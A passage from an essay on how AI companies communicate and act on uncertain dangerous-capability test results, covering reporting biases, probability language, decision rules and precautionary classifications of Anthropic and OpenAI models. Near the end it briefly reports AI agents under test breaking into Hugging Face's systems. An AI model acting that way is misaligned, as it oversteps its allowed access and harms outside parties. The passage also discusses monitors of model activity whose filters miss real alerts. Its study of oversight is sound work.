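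People were also less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault and believed they had time to fix it. A tester whose result is ambiguous because they set the time limit too low therefore has a reason to rerun the test quietly before telling anyone. That is often good practice, but it delays the news, and if the release date arrives first, leaders may decide without knowing about the result.

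Reporting can get worse when the audience is more senior. Project managers said they would be less truthful about a project that a senior executive had repeatedly championed, and one interviewee said that reporting such bad news would probably be "career suicide". Among members of a professional association asked about a hypothetical failing project, trust in their supervisor had the strongest effect on whether they would expose it. In several cases from state government, staff responded to audits by hiding more, which led the auditors to increase their scrutiny and made the staff more defensive still. These few cases from one kind of institution do not show that outside review of AI companies would backfire, but they suggest that reviewers need the cooperation of the people whose work they check.

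Bad news about a project often reflects badly on the manager who reports it, whereas discovering a dangerous capability can show that a tester is good at the job and may bring the safety team more staff or influence. But the same finding can delay a product that colleagues have spent months building, which gives the tester a reason to play it down. Either incentive could be stronger, so the strong tilt towards optimism in software projects may not carry over to test results. It is more likely to appear in reports from the people who built the model, or in reports on how well its safeguards work.

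Leaders may not act on bad news even when it reaches them. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked for its first weeks. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March. According to news reports cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, some senior White House officials heard about the warning in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track.

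### When leaders hear a warning and continue

Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in research on auditors whose warnings about failing software projects had no effect. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) uses the term for cases where a manager does not hear, ignores or overrules a report of bad news and continues a failing course of action. These responses look the same from outside because the project continues. But only a manager who overrules the report has considered and rejected it, and so is likely to be able to explain why.

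*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes an early experiment in which 60 students received a negative report on a software project and information about the person who wrote it. Some reporters were described as tending to "cry wolf", to make them seem less credible. Participants considered the report more relevant when it came from a credible reporter, and those who considered it relevant were more willing to change course. The reporter's gender also affected perceived relevance.

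*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a similar experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each student played a project leader who had received a report of serious problems and had to choose between launching the system and holding it for further testing. AI companies face much the same choice before a release. Cuellar varied the reporter's credibility and whether the reporter's job included reporting on projects. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was, as did the risk they saw in the project. A student's appetite for risk also affected the final choice.

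Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, again found that perceived relevance and perceived risk linked the reporter's characteristics to the decision. The men in their study perceived less risk than the women and were more likely to continue the project. Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, say that this replication gave only partial support for the effect of the reporter's official role, and that Cuellar found only partial support for the cultural differences he expected when he repeated an experiment in the United States, Germany and China.

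If the effect of an official role is real, leaders may pay less attention to an objection in Anthropic's internal comments than to one from someone whose job is to advise them. But the evidence comes from individuals reading a scenario, and leaders may have other reasons to take a comment seriously if it also reaches the board.

The messenger's relationship with the leader also matters. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments that presented the messenger as either a partner or an opponent. People who saw the messenger as a partner found the warning more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue with the project. An evaluator who works closely with the product team may therefore be taken more seriously, but that closeness can also make the evaluator less independent. The EU Code of Practice protects the independence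 of the executive who monitors risk, but does nothing to make other leaders see that person as a partner.

Researchers know less about the message itself. Cuellar noted in 2007 that nobody had studied how a message's characteristics affected the receiver. Nuijten and colleagues later tested framing and found that the messenger's status as a partner mattered less when outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, and more when the decision-maker felt highly in control of the project. In Cuellar's thesis, an illusion of control and a highly politicised setting each made people more likely to disregard a warning. The two findings on control are compatible, since a leader who feels in control may disregard more warnings overall but still make an exception for a trusted partner.

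Another approach is to tell managers what their peers have done. IIA Netherlands' *Effectiveness of the internal audit function* describes research in which an auditor told managers that most project managers in the same position had changed course or stopped. This comparison was most useful when the auditor acted as a partner, and could be counterproductive when the auditor acted as an opponent. An AI company's few peers are also its rivals, and if they have already released similar models, the comparison may encourage the company's leaders to go ahead.

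### What changes when the warning itself is doubtful

Students playing project leaders do not risk their jobs, and they read about a project for minutes instead of working on it for years. These experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. The field is also narrow, and Keil co-authored much of the work. Sarens and Nuijten add 11 real cases described by internal auditors. But the auditors chose cases they could easily recall, and the researchers did not interview the managers who had supposedly ignored the auditors' warnings. Those managers might have remembered the warnings as vague, late or wrong.

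A more serious limitation for dangerous-capability findings is that research on the deaf effect starts from a failing project, so a leader who continues makes a mistake by definition. Sarens and Nuijten also explicitly assume that the messenger is well informed and objective. Neither condition holds when the testers do not know whether the model has crossed a threshold. If a chief executive understands their doubts and releases the model anyway, an observer who sees only the release cannot tell whether the chief executive was reckless or judged the evidence correctly.

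Discounting a messenger who has cried wolf can also be reasonable. How much a warning should change a leader's mind depends on how often the tester warns about dangerous models compared with harmless ones:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (share of dangerous models that draw a warning ÷ share of harmless models that draw one)

If one model in ten is dangerous, and a tester warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a warning raises the chance of danger from 10% to 50%. A warning from a second tester, who catches just as many dangerous models but also warns about 60% of harmless ones, raises it only to about 14%. A leader should take the first tester's warning more seriously, and the students who paid less attention to an unreliable reporter were following the same logic.

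Paying less attention to testers whose past warnings seem wrong is unfair to those who report doubt accurately. A tester who says that each of five models has a 20% chance of being dangerous should expect about four to be harmless. If the leader remembers these reports as five warnings, the tester appears to have been wrong four times and may get less attention the next time. The leader could avoid this by recording the stated likelihoods and comparing them with what happened. But a company seldom finds out whether a model had a dangerous capability, particularly if its safeguards worked, so the tester may never be able to show that the estimates were right.

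## How can uncertainty be written so that leaders read it correctly?

A company can check a tester's past estimates against what happened only if the tester stated them clearly. American intelligence agencies and climate scientists have worked for decades on how to state estimates clearly. Both now ask writers to say how likely a claim is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgement.

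### Likelihood and confidence

The chance of rolling a six on an ordinary die is one in six. That likelihood is low, but confidence in it is high, because learning more about the die would not change the figure. The reverse can happen when a developer tests a model in a hurry. Suppose its last ten small models all fell well below the threshold for cyber attack, and staff have time for only one short test of the eleventh. They might estimate an 80% chance that it is also below the threshold. That likelihood is fairly high, but confidence in it is low, because a proper test could move it to 99% or to 20%.

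The likelihood matters most if the company must decide immediately. Confidence helps leaders judge whether to wait for more testing, because testing is most useful when it could change the likelihood estimate a lot.

Likelihood and confidence partly depend on each other. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. It makes no sense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because only strong evidence can justify near certainty. A memo has the same flaw if its writer claims that a model "almost certainly" lacks an ability but admits that the tests were poor.

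Writers also sometimes state their confidence but leave out the likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites an American intelligence estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be technically capable of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Read literally, the sentence presents a future event as certain, and a reader cannot tell whether the analysts meant 99% or 80%. "We are highly confident that the model is below the threshold" is ambiguous in the same way.

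Specialists disagree about what confidence should measure. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) divided it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts could hold, and how far new information might shift the estimate. When they varied these separately in a survey experiment, each had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision. A label such as "moderate confidence" combines all three. A leader learns much more from a tester who writes "low confidence, because we ran only 20 tasks and could run 60 more by Friday".

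### Sherman Kent and the intelligence standard

The American system began with a misunderstanding. In March 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, took this to mean odds of about 65%. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent asked the members of the Board of National Estimates what they thought it meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A government might reasonably ignore a 20% chance of war and mobilise at 80%, so a phrase they could all accept had hidden a serious disagreement.

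In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) argues for more precise language. He describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, a judgement that better information could settle. Finally, he says that the country could easily lengthen the runways, which leaves open whether it will.

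A briefing on an AI model can mix three kinds of statement. "The model solved 6 of 20 tasks" is a fact. "The model could probably help a novice in a laboratory" is a judgement that a better test could confirm or refute. "Terrorists could use it" depends on what people choose to do. If a briefing states all three in the same tone, a leader may think the third is as well established as the first.

Kent's attempt to attach numbers to words did not prevail at the time, according to a note on Kent's essay in the agency's archive. Numbers are now part of the official standard. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies. To express a likelihood, analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms:

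| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The standard strongly discourages mixing the two sets. It also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" must therefore be split into two sentences.

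ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and how much a conclusion depends on assumptions. They must assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an improbable event would have a large impact, and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their view. They also have to say whether a judgement differs from the one they previously published. They must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, which rules out the defensive vagueness that Kent complained about.

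The table is less useful for rare catastrophes. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%, so a fivefold increase in the risk of a deadly attack might not change the wording. The table also has no term for a likelihood below 1%. For harms as large as those that safety frameworks describe, a leader needs the number as well as the word.

The rules on confidence have worked less well than the table. National Intelligence University staff described the agencies' struggles with them, using information up to April 2019. After failures that included the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, Congress decided in 2004 that evaluators should check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies agreed on high, moderate and low, but not on the criteria for each. All gave most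 weight to source quality, while some also counted the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director told staff who prepared the president's daily briefing to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 version of ICD 203 included this idea, but the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. An AI company that copied the labels without agreeing on criteria could expect the same confusion.

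### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. In its fourth assessment, its three working groups used different scales to describe uncertainty, and one gave no probabilities. The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) set out a common approach for the fifth assessment.

The IPCC's guidance gives more detail than ICD 203 on how to judge confidence. Authors consider the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far experts agree. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which uses the same system, lists five confidence levels from very low to very high and explains that evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good evidence agree. Authors express likelihood separately, as a probability. They must also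 write a traceable account of how they assessed the evidence, so that readers can follow a short conclusion back to its sources.

For an AI company, the attention to agreement is the most useful part. Two testing teams might both report low confidence, one because it has very little data and the other because its members interpret plenty of data in opposite ways. More tests would probably help the first team, while the second may need an outside expert or a decision about what the threshold means.

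The two systems also define the same words differently. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% in the IPCC's scale, but 55% to 80% in ICD 203. An intelligence analyst would therefore call a 60% chance "likely" when a climate scientist would not, and would call a 90% chance "very likely" when a climate scientist might call it "likely". A company that hires from both fields could easily repeat the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia.

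### What readers make of the words

A defined scale helps only if readers use the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some saw only the probability words, some could also consult the IPCC's conversion table, and others saw a numerical range next to the word in the sentence. People tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table, but their readings were more accurate when the numbers were in the sentence. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

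A glossary at the front of a risk report will therefore not help much. The number has to appear next to the word every time the word is used. It is also more likely to be kept there when someone copies the sentence into a shorter document. Both studies tested members of the public, whereas a chief executive can ask what "unlikely" means. But leaders who think they already know what it means have no reason to ask.

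Staff may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true value was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A team that writes "between 15% and 52%" should therefore lose less credibility than one that writes "there is considerable uncertainty about this result". However, the participants had little at stake. An executive who wants to launch a product may trust the testers completely and still use a wide interval as an excuse to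 disregard their findings.

### Do numbers suggest false precision?

The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. A tester who feels vaguely worried may write "30%", and a leader may assume that the figure was calculated. Critics of the American system have made the same complaint about confidence levels, a term that comes from statistics but is used there without the formulas.

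*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour, using survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. However, when participants estimated probabilities themselves, as a report's writers do, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were least accurate.

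The extra detail in a number can also be real information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad categories like those intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This is good evidence for using numbers when the people giving them forecast often and learn how accurate they were. Testers in AI companies rarely get that feedback, so they have more reason to give a range such as "between 15% and 35%", which shows that the estimate is imprecise but still gives a leader far more information than "unlikely".

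### What AI researchers recommend

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how confident a decision-maker should be in the yes-or-no claim at the end of a safety case. Their example was a case arguing that a model could not add unacceptably to cyber attacks. They took a small part of the argument with seven elements and assumed that the elements were independent and all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every element (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each element, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%.

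With this method, each further claim adds some doubt, so a more thorough case gets a lower score than a superficial one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same team and budget may lie behind several elements. They agree with the method's inventors that the numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than as a trusted overall figure. A leader who saw only the final percentage would probably misread it.

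Barrett and colleagues advise showing executives several judgements side by side. At a minimum, a diagram should show ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence, with a short text to explain it. The evaluator can add a "sentencing statement", a signed judgement that sets out the reasoning, the doubts the evaluator explored and the evidence that could disprove the claim. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" need definitions, for example a stated probability of losses above a stated sum. Barrett and colleagues also want companies to test these documents on readers, in trials run by people who did not design the documents. Such trials are sensible because their preference for diagrams comes from general research on communicating risk, and they did not try the diagrams on AI executives.

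They also recommend stating the chance that something will go wrong instead of the chance that it will not, since positive wording can encourage people to take risks. Negative wording protects against complacency but could make a weak signal sound worse than it is. Giving both figures ("a 10% chance that the model has the ability and a 90% chance that it does not") favours neither reading.

A leader also needs enough detail about the test to know what a score means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should publish about chemical and biological tests, drawn up with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives each one a full point, half a point or nothing. A report must state how many questions the test contained, how many times the developer ran it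 and how uncertain the score is. It must also describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and any safeguards active during the test.

Under the criteria on interpretation, developers should say which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. A test can give stronger evidence for one conclusion than for the other. In an invented example, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, but a score above 60% is only slight evidence that it has the skill. Developers should also say what results would have changed their conclusion, how the model might improve over the next three to six months, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

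STREAM also asks developers to report notable disagreements. For full credit, they have to summarise the dispute and explain how they dealt with it, for instance by telling senior leaders before the decision. In the sample text, three of eight team members object to a "medium risk" rating, for different reasons. Outside experts side with the majority by two to one, the chief executive hears both positions, and the company keeps the rating but agrees to retest sooner. A developer that had no disagreements must say so and explain how it would have handled them, which makes it harder to imply agreement by leaving dissent out of the report.

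McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it fully. They wrote it for outside readers, but most of the criteria would suit an internal memo. The main omission is that no criterion covers the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A company could therefore meet all 28 criteria without making clear to its chief executive what "medium risk" means.

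While the advice above concerns the writer, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focus on the reader in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that time pressure and AI-generated documents are making it easier to produce a convincing safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and gives evidence of that understanding.

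The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company faces that decision rather than another. The decision-maker should be able to reason through each of these, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. In one proposed exercise, the decision-maker defends the case without help from AI. In another, they deal with a plausible but flawed argument written by a machine.

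Leaders can rely on someone else's understanding if they say that they are doing so and why it is justified. They also keep a register of what they do not understand, noting whether the decision depends on each item. A chief executive may not need to know how a scoring program works. But if the decision depends on whether the test allowed enough time, and the chief executive does not know, that is a reason to find out or postpone the decision. The register could therefore preserve some of the doubts that are lost as a finding moves up a company.

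The idea is promising but almost untested. Four people tried it for 12 weeks, playing expert and decision-maker for a fictional robotics company. They wrote the tests of understanding but have not yet used them on anyone. Preparing the statements did make team members notice gaps in their own understanding, even though they had helped to build the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify trust in a chain of advice, in which a chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. It is also unclear who inside a company could tell the chief executive that he or she had failed a test of understanding.

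### One finding, written three ways

A hypothetical developer gives a new model 20 tasks in which it must find out why a laboratory procedure failed. Before the test, the developer set an alert level of a 50% success rate, at which staff must treat the model as possibly able to give a novice expert help. The model solves 6 tasks (30%). The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 15% to 52%. The model's search tool stops working in five of the tasks, and the model fails all five.

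A vague memo might say:

> The model shows some capability in biology, but we consider serious risk unlikely at this stage. These results should be interpreted with caution.

Nobody could prove a sentence wrong if it offers only "unlikely", "serious risk" and advice to be cautious, which may be why people write such sentences. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, "serious risk" has no definition, and the advice to be cautious leaves unclear whether the true result is more likely to be higher or lower than the reported one. Leaders can therefore read the sentence as support for whichever they already want, releasing the model or delaying it.

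Another writer might try to be exact:

> The model scored 30.0%, and there is a 3.9% probability that it has reached the alert level.

The arithmetic is correct. If every success rate was equally probable before the test, and the 20 tasks are a random sample of the relevant work, 6 successes leave a 3.9% chance that the true rate is above 50%. But the calculation counts the five tasks with a broken tool as genuine failures, and assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance. The decimal place makes the figure look authoritative, but rounding it to 4% would not help, because the assumptions behind it would still be missing.

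A better memo is longer:

> We do not think this model has reached the alert level for biology, but our evidence is weak and we can improve it before the release date. The model solved 6 of 20 tasks (30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%). We set the alert level at 50% before the test. We judge it unlikely (about 25%) that the model would solve half of such tasks with working tools and good prompts. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we ran only 20 tasks and the search tool broke in five of them. The strongest argument against our view is that the model failed all five of those tasks, and four more successes would have put it at the alert level. Two of the six testers find this convincing, put the chance at about 50%, and recommend treating the model as if it had reached the alert level until we have retested it. A retest with a working tool and 60 new tasks would take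 eight days. If the model solved 20 or fewer, the top of the interval would fall to about 46% and we would lower our estimate. If it solved 30 or more, we would treat it as having reached the alert level. A result in between would leave the question open.

The 25% is a judgement, and it is much higher than 3.9% because it allows for the broken tool and possibly weak elicitation. The memo gives likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires. It includes the dissenters' own estimate and recommendation, so the chief executive can see that a third of the team would act differently. It also shows what an eight-day delay would achieve.

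It takes more than a minute to read, which is too long for briefing a chief executive on 30 tests. Most results will be far enough from any alert level to need only a line. For results close to an alert level, the testers can write the short version themselves instead of leaving it to someone who has not seen the evidence: "Biology: unlikely (25%) to have reached the alert level. Low confidence. Two of six testers disagree. A retest takes eight days."

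## How sure must a company be before it acts on a finding?

A chief executive who learns that a model has a 25% chance of having reached its alert level still has to decide what to do. How sure the company needs to be depends on what it would give up by taking a precaution and how much harm the precaution would prevent.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a precaution costs C, and would avert a loss of L if the model has the dangerous capability. If the probability that the model has it is p, the precaution averts p × L on average. It therefore pays when

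p × L > C, or p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action level, the probability above which the company should act. Imagine a developer that can add safeguards to a model for $10 million, and expects them to avert a loss of $1 billion if the model can carry out serious cyber attacks. Its action level is 1%, so it should add the safeguards even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

The developer also has a test. Before running it, staff put the chance that the model has the capability at 10%. The test detects the capability in 70% of models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack it. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

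| | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total | Chance that a model in this row has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 70 | 45 | 115 | 61% |
| Negative result | 30 | 855 | 885 | 3.4% |
| All models | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A negative result lowers the chance that the model has the capability, but only to 3.4%. That is more than three times the 1% action level, so the developer should still add the safeguards. To bring the chance below 1%, the test would have to detect at least 92% of the models that have the capability. A second negative result from an equally good, independent test would still leave a 1.1% chance. Two real tests would probably share the same weak prompts or missing tools, so the second would lower the chance by less.

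The same test could settle a decision about a more expensive precaution. If the developer were considering withholding the model, at a cost of $200 million, the action level would be 20%. The developer would release the model after a negative result and withhold it after a positive one. A finding can therefore be strong enough to justify safeguards but too weak to justify withholding the model.

### What the rule leaves out

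L is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has a record of catastrophic attacks carried out with AI. Two executives may agree that the chance is 3.4%, but if one puts L at $1 billion and the other at $100 million, their action levels are 1% and 10%, so the first will act and the second will not. More testing of the model will not resolve their disagreement. The estimate must also account for the chance that someone tries to misuse the capability, and for safeguards that only partly work. If the safeguards would stop only half the harm, L halves and the first executive's action level doubles to 2%.

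The company bears C, while most of L would fall on other people. A company that counts only its own legal costs and lost customers will use a smaller L, and so demand more certainty than the public would want, even if it accepts every test result.

The rule also treats the decision as a choice between acting now and never acting, although a company can often test for longer. Suppose the precaution costs $50 million, which makes the action level 5%. Without a test, the developer would act on the 10% estimate and pay $50 million. With the test, it would pay only after a positive result and would accept an average loss of about $34 million after a negative one. Its average cost would fall to about $36 million, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $14 million, including the cost of delay. If the precaution cost only $10 million, the test would be worth nothing for this decision,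 because the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result.

### Four cases of acting without proof

A company that makes a precautionary classification acts before it has finished testing, then continues to test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever staff could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. In effect, the policy required action even at a low probability that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did not specify that probability. "We cannot rule it out" would be true whether the probability were 3% or 60%.

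Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced classifications of this kind. The Anthropic wording in the table comes from *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The OpenAI wording comes from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and two posts about GPT-6 Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

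| Model and date | Capability in question | The company's words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or use weapons of mass destruction | "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Meaningfully helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" |
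| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Removing the obstacles to large-scale cyber operations ("High") | "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough" |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Attacking well-protected systems without human help ("Critical") | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | The same | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" |

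None of these statements gives a probability. The sentence about ChatGPT agent is the easiest to misread, because some readers will take a lack of definitive evidence as reassurance, when it is compatible with almost any likelihood short of certainty. The statement about Claude Opus 4 is about the need for a set of protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it describes the model's abilities only indirectly.

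Anthropic applied the protections because Claude Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks, and because some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested. When the model launched, Anthropic was still investigating whether it needed the protections, and reserved the right to remove them. Anthropic had also decided after the previous launch to build them early, partly to gain practice.

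Results were mixed for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten difficult questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. On a set of virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed too. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts found that it often matched a specialist's knowledge, but that its mistakes could set a user with some experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

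OpenAI's previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across. It did not claim that any one result was decisive. This is a good reason for caution, because a company that compares each model only with the one before it could cross a threshold without seeing an alarming jump. In Fortune (2025), one of OpenAI's staff acknowledged the uncertainty but said that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

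The precaution then became routine. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about GPT-5 and was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026. A provisional classification can last indefinitely if nobody settles the original question.

OpenAI gave a clearer account of its reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a warning score, which it called a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests were easier than real attacks.

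One of these tests used simulated computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, against eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, and the networks were less well defended than a hardened target. Irregular, a security company, also gave the model multi-stage attacks to carry out under realistic constraints, and it completed none. The system card's "cannot rule out" was a fair description of this mixed evidence. On the day the card came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that doubt and posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

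### What changed between the two Astra statements?

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, which it described as preliminary, and gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

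By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, some of which it disclosed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

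Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it linked several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These demonstrations are much closer to the Critical threshold than a benchmark of known flaws, because the threshold requires attacks on flaws defenders don't know about.

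OpenAI gave the same definition of Critical in both posts, so it did not reach the firmer conclusion by changing the threshold. But the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and attacks "without human intervention", while the later post describes only one browser and one operating system and omits how much the experts helped. It also does not specify which tests OpenAI had run by 7 August, so an outsider cannot tell which result changed OpenAI's mind. The published evidence makes the designation plausible but does not fully demonstrate it. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it considered too sensitive to publish. It also had a commercial reason to rate its own model as highly capable, although the designation brought burdensome restrictions.

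The drawbacks of OpenAI's caution in August were small compared with those of waiting. If the company had tightened security only after the later demonstrations, it would have continued developing the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks, and it eventually judged that model Critical.

### What false alarms cost

A low action level produces many false alarms. The developer in the example would add safeguards to all 1,000 models, although 900 did not need them. Spending $10 billion to avert $100 billion in harm is an excellent return, but anyone who judged the policy by how often the danger was real would conclude that it failed 90% of the time. The American officials who ordered mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 were judged the same way when the epidemic never came.

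Safeguards against misuse also burden users. They usually include classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and can block them. Most of the requests they flag may be harmless, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of malicious sessions but also flags 1% of innocent ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. Anthropic called false positives inevitable, but expected its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 to affect only a narrow range of traffic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to a weaker model instead.

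Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security. OpenAI also initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Many people who lose access under such a rule are defenders, who would use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses, so an unnecessary restriction can reduce security as well as sales.

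Reducing false alarms can mean missing real ones. Anthropic uses a two-stage system to monitor its own models' activity inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives. The few staff who review the alerts by hand could not have coped without such a filter. But a company that relies on monitoring to make up for uncertain test results needs to know how many real problems the filter discards.

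Precautions can also slow research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training, "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Not all of this was due to the doubt about Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

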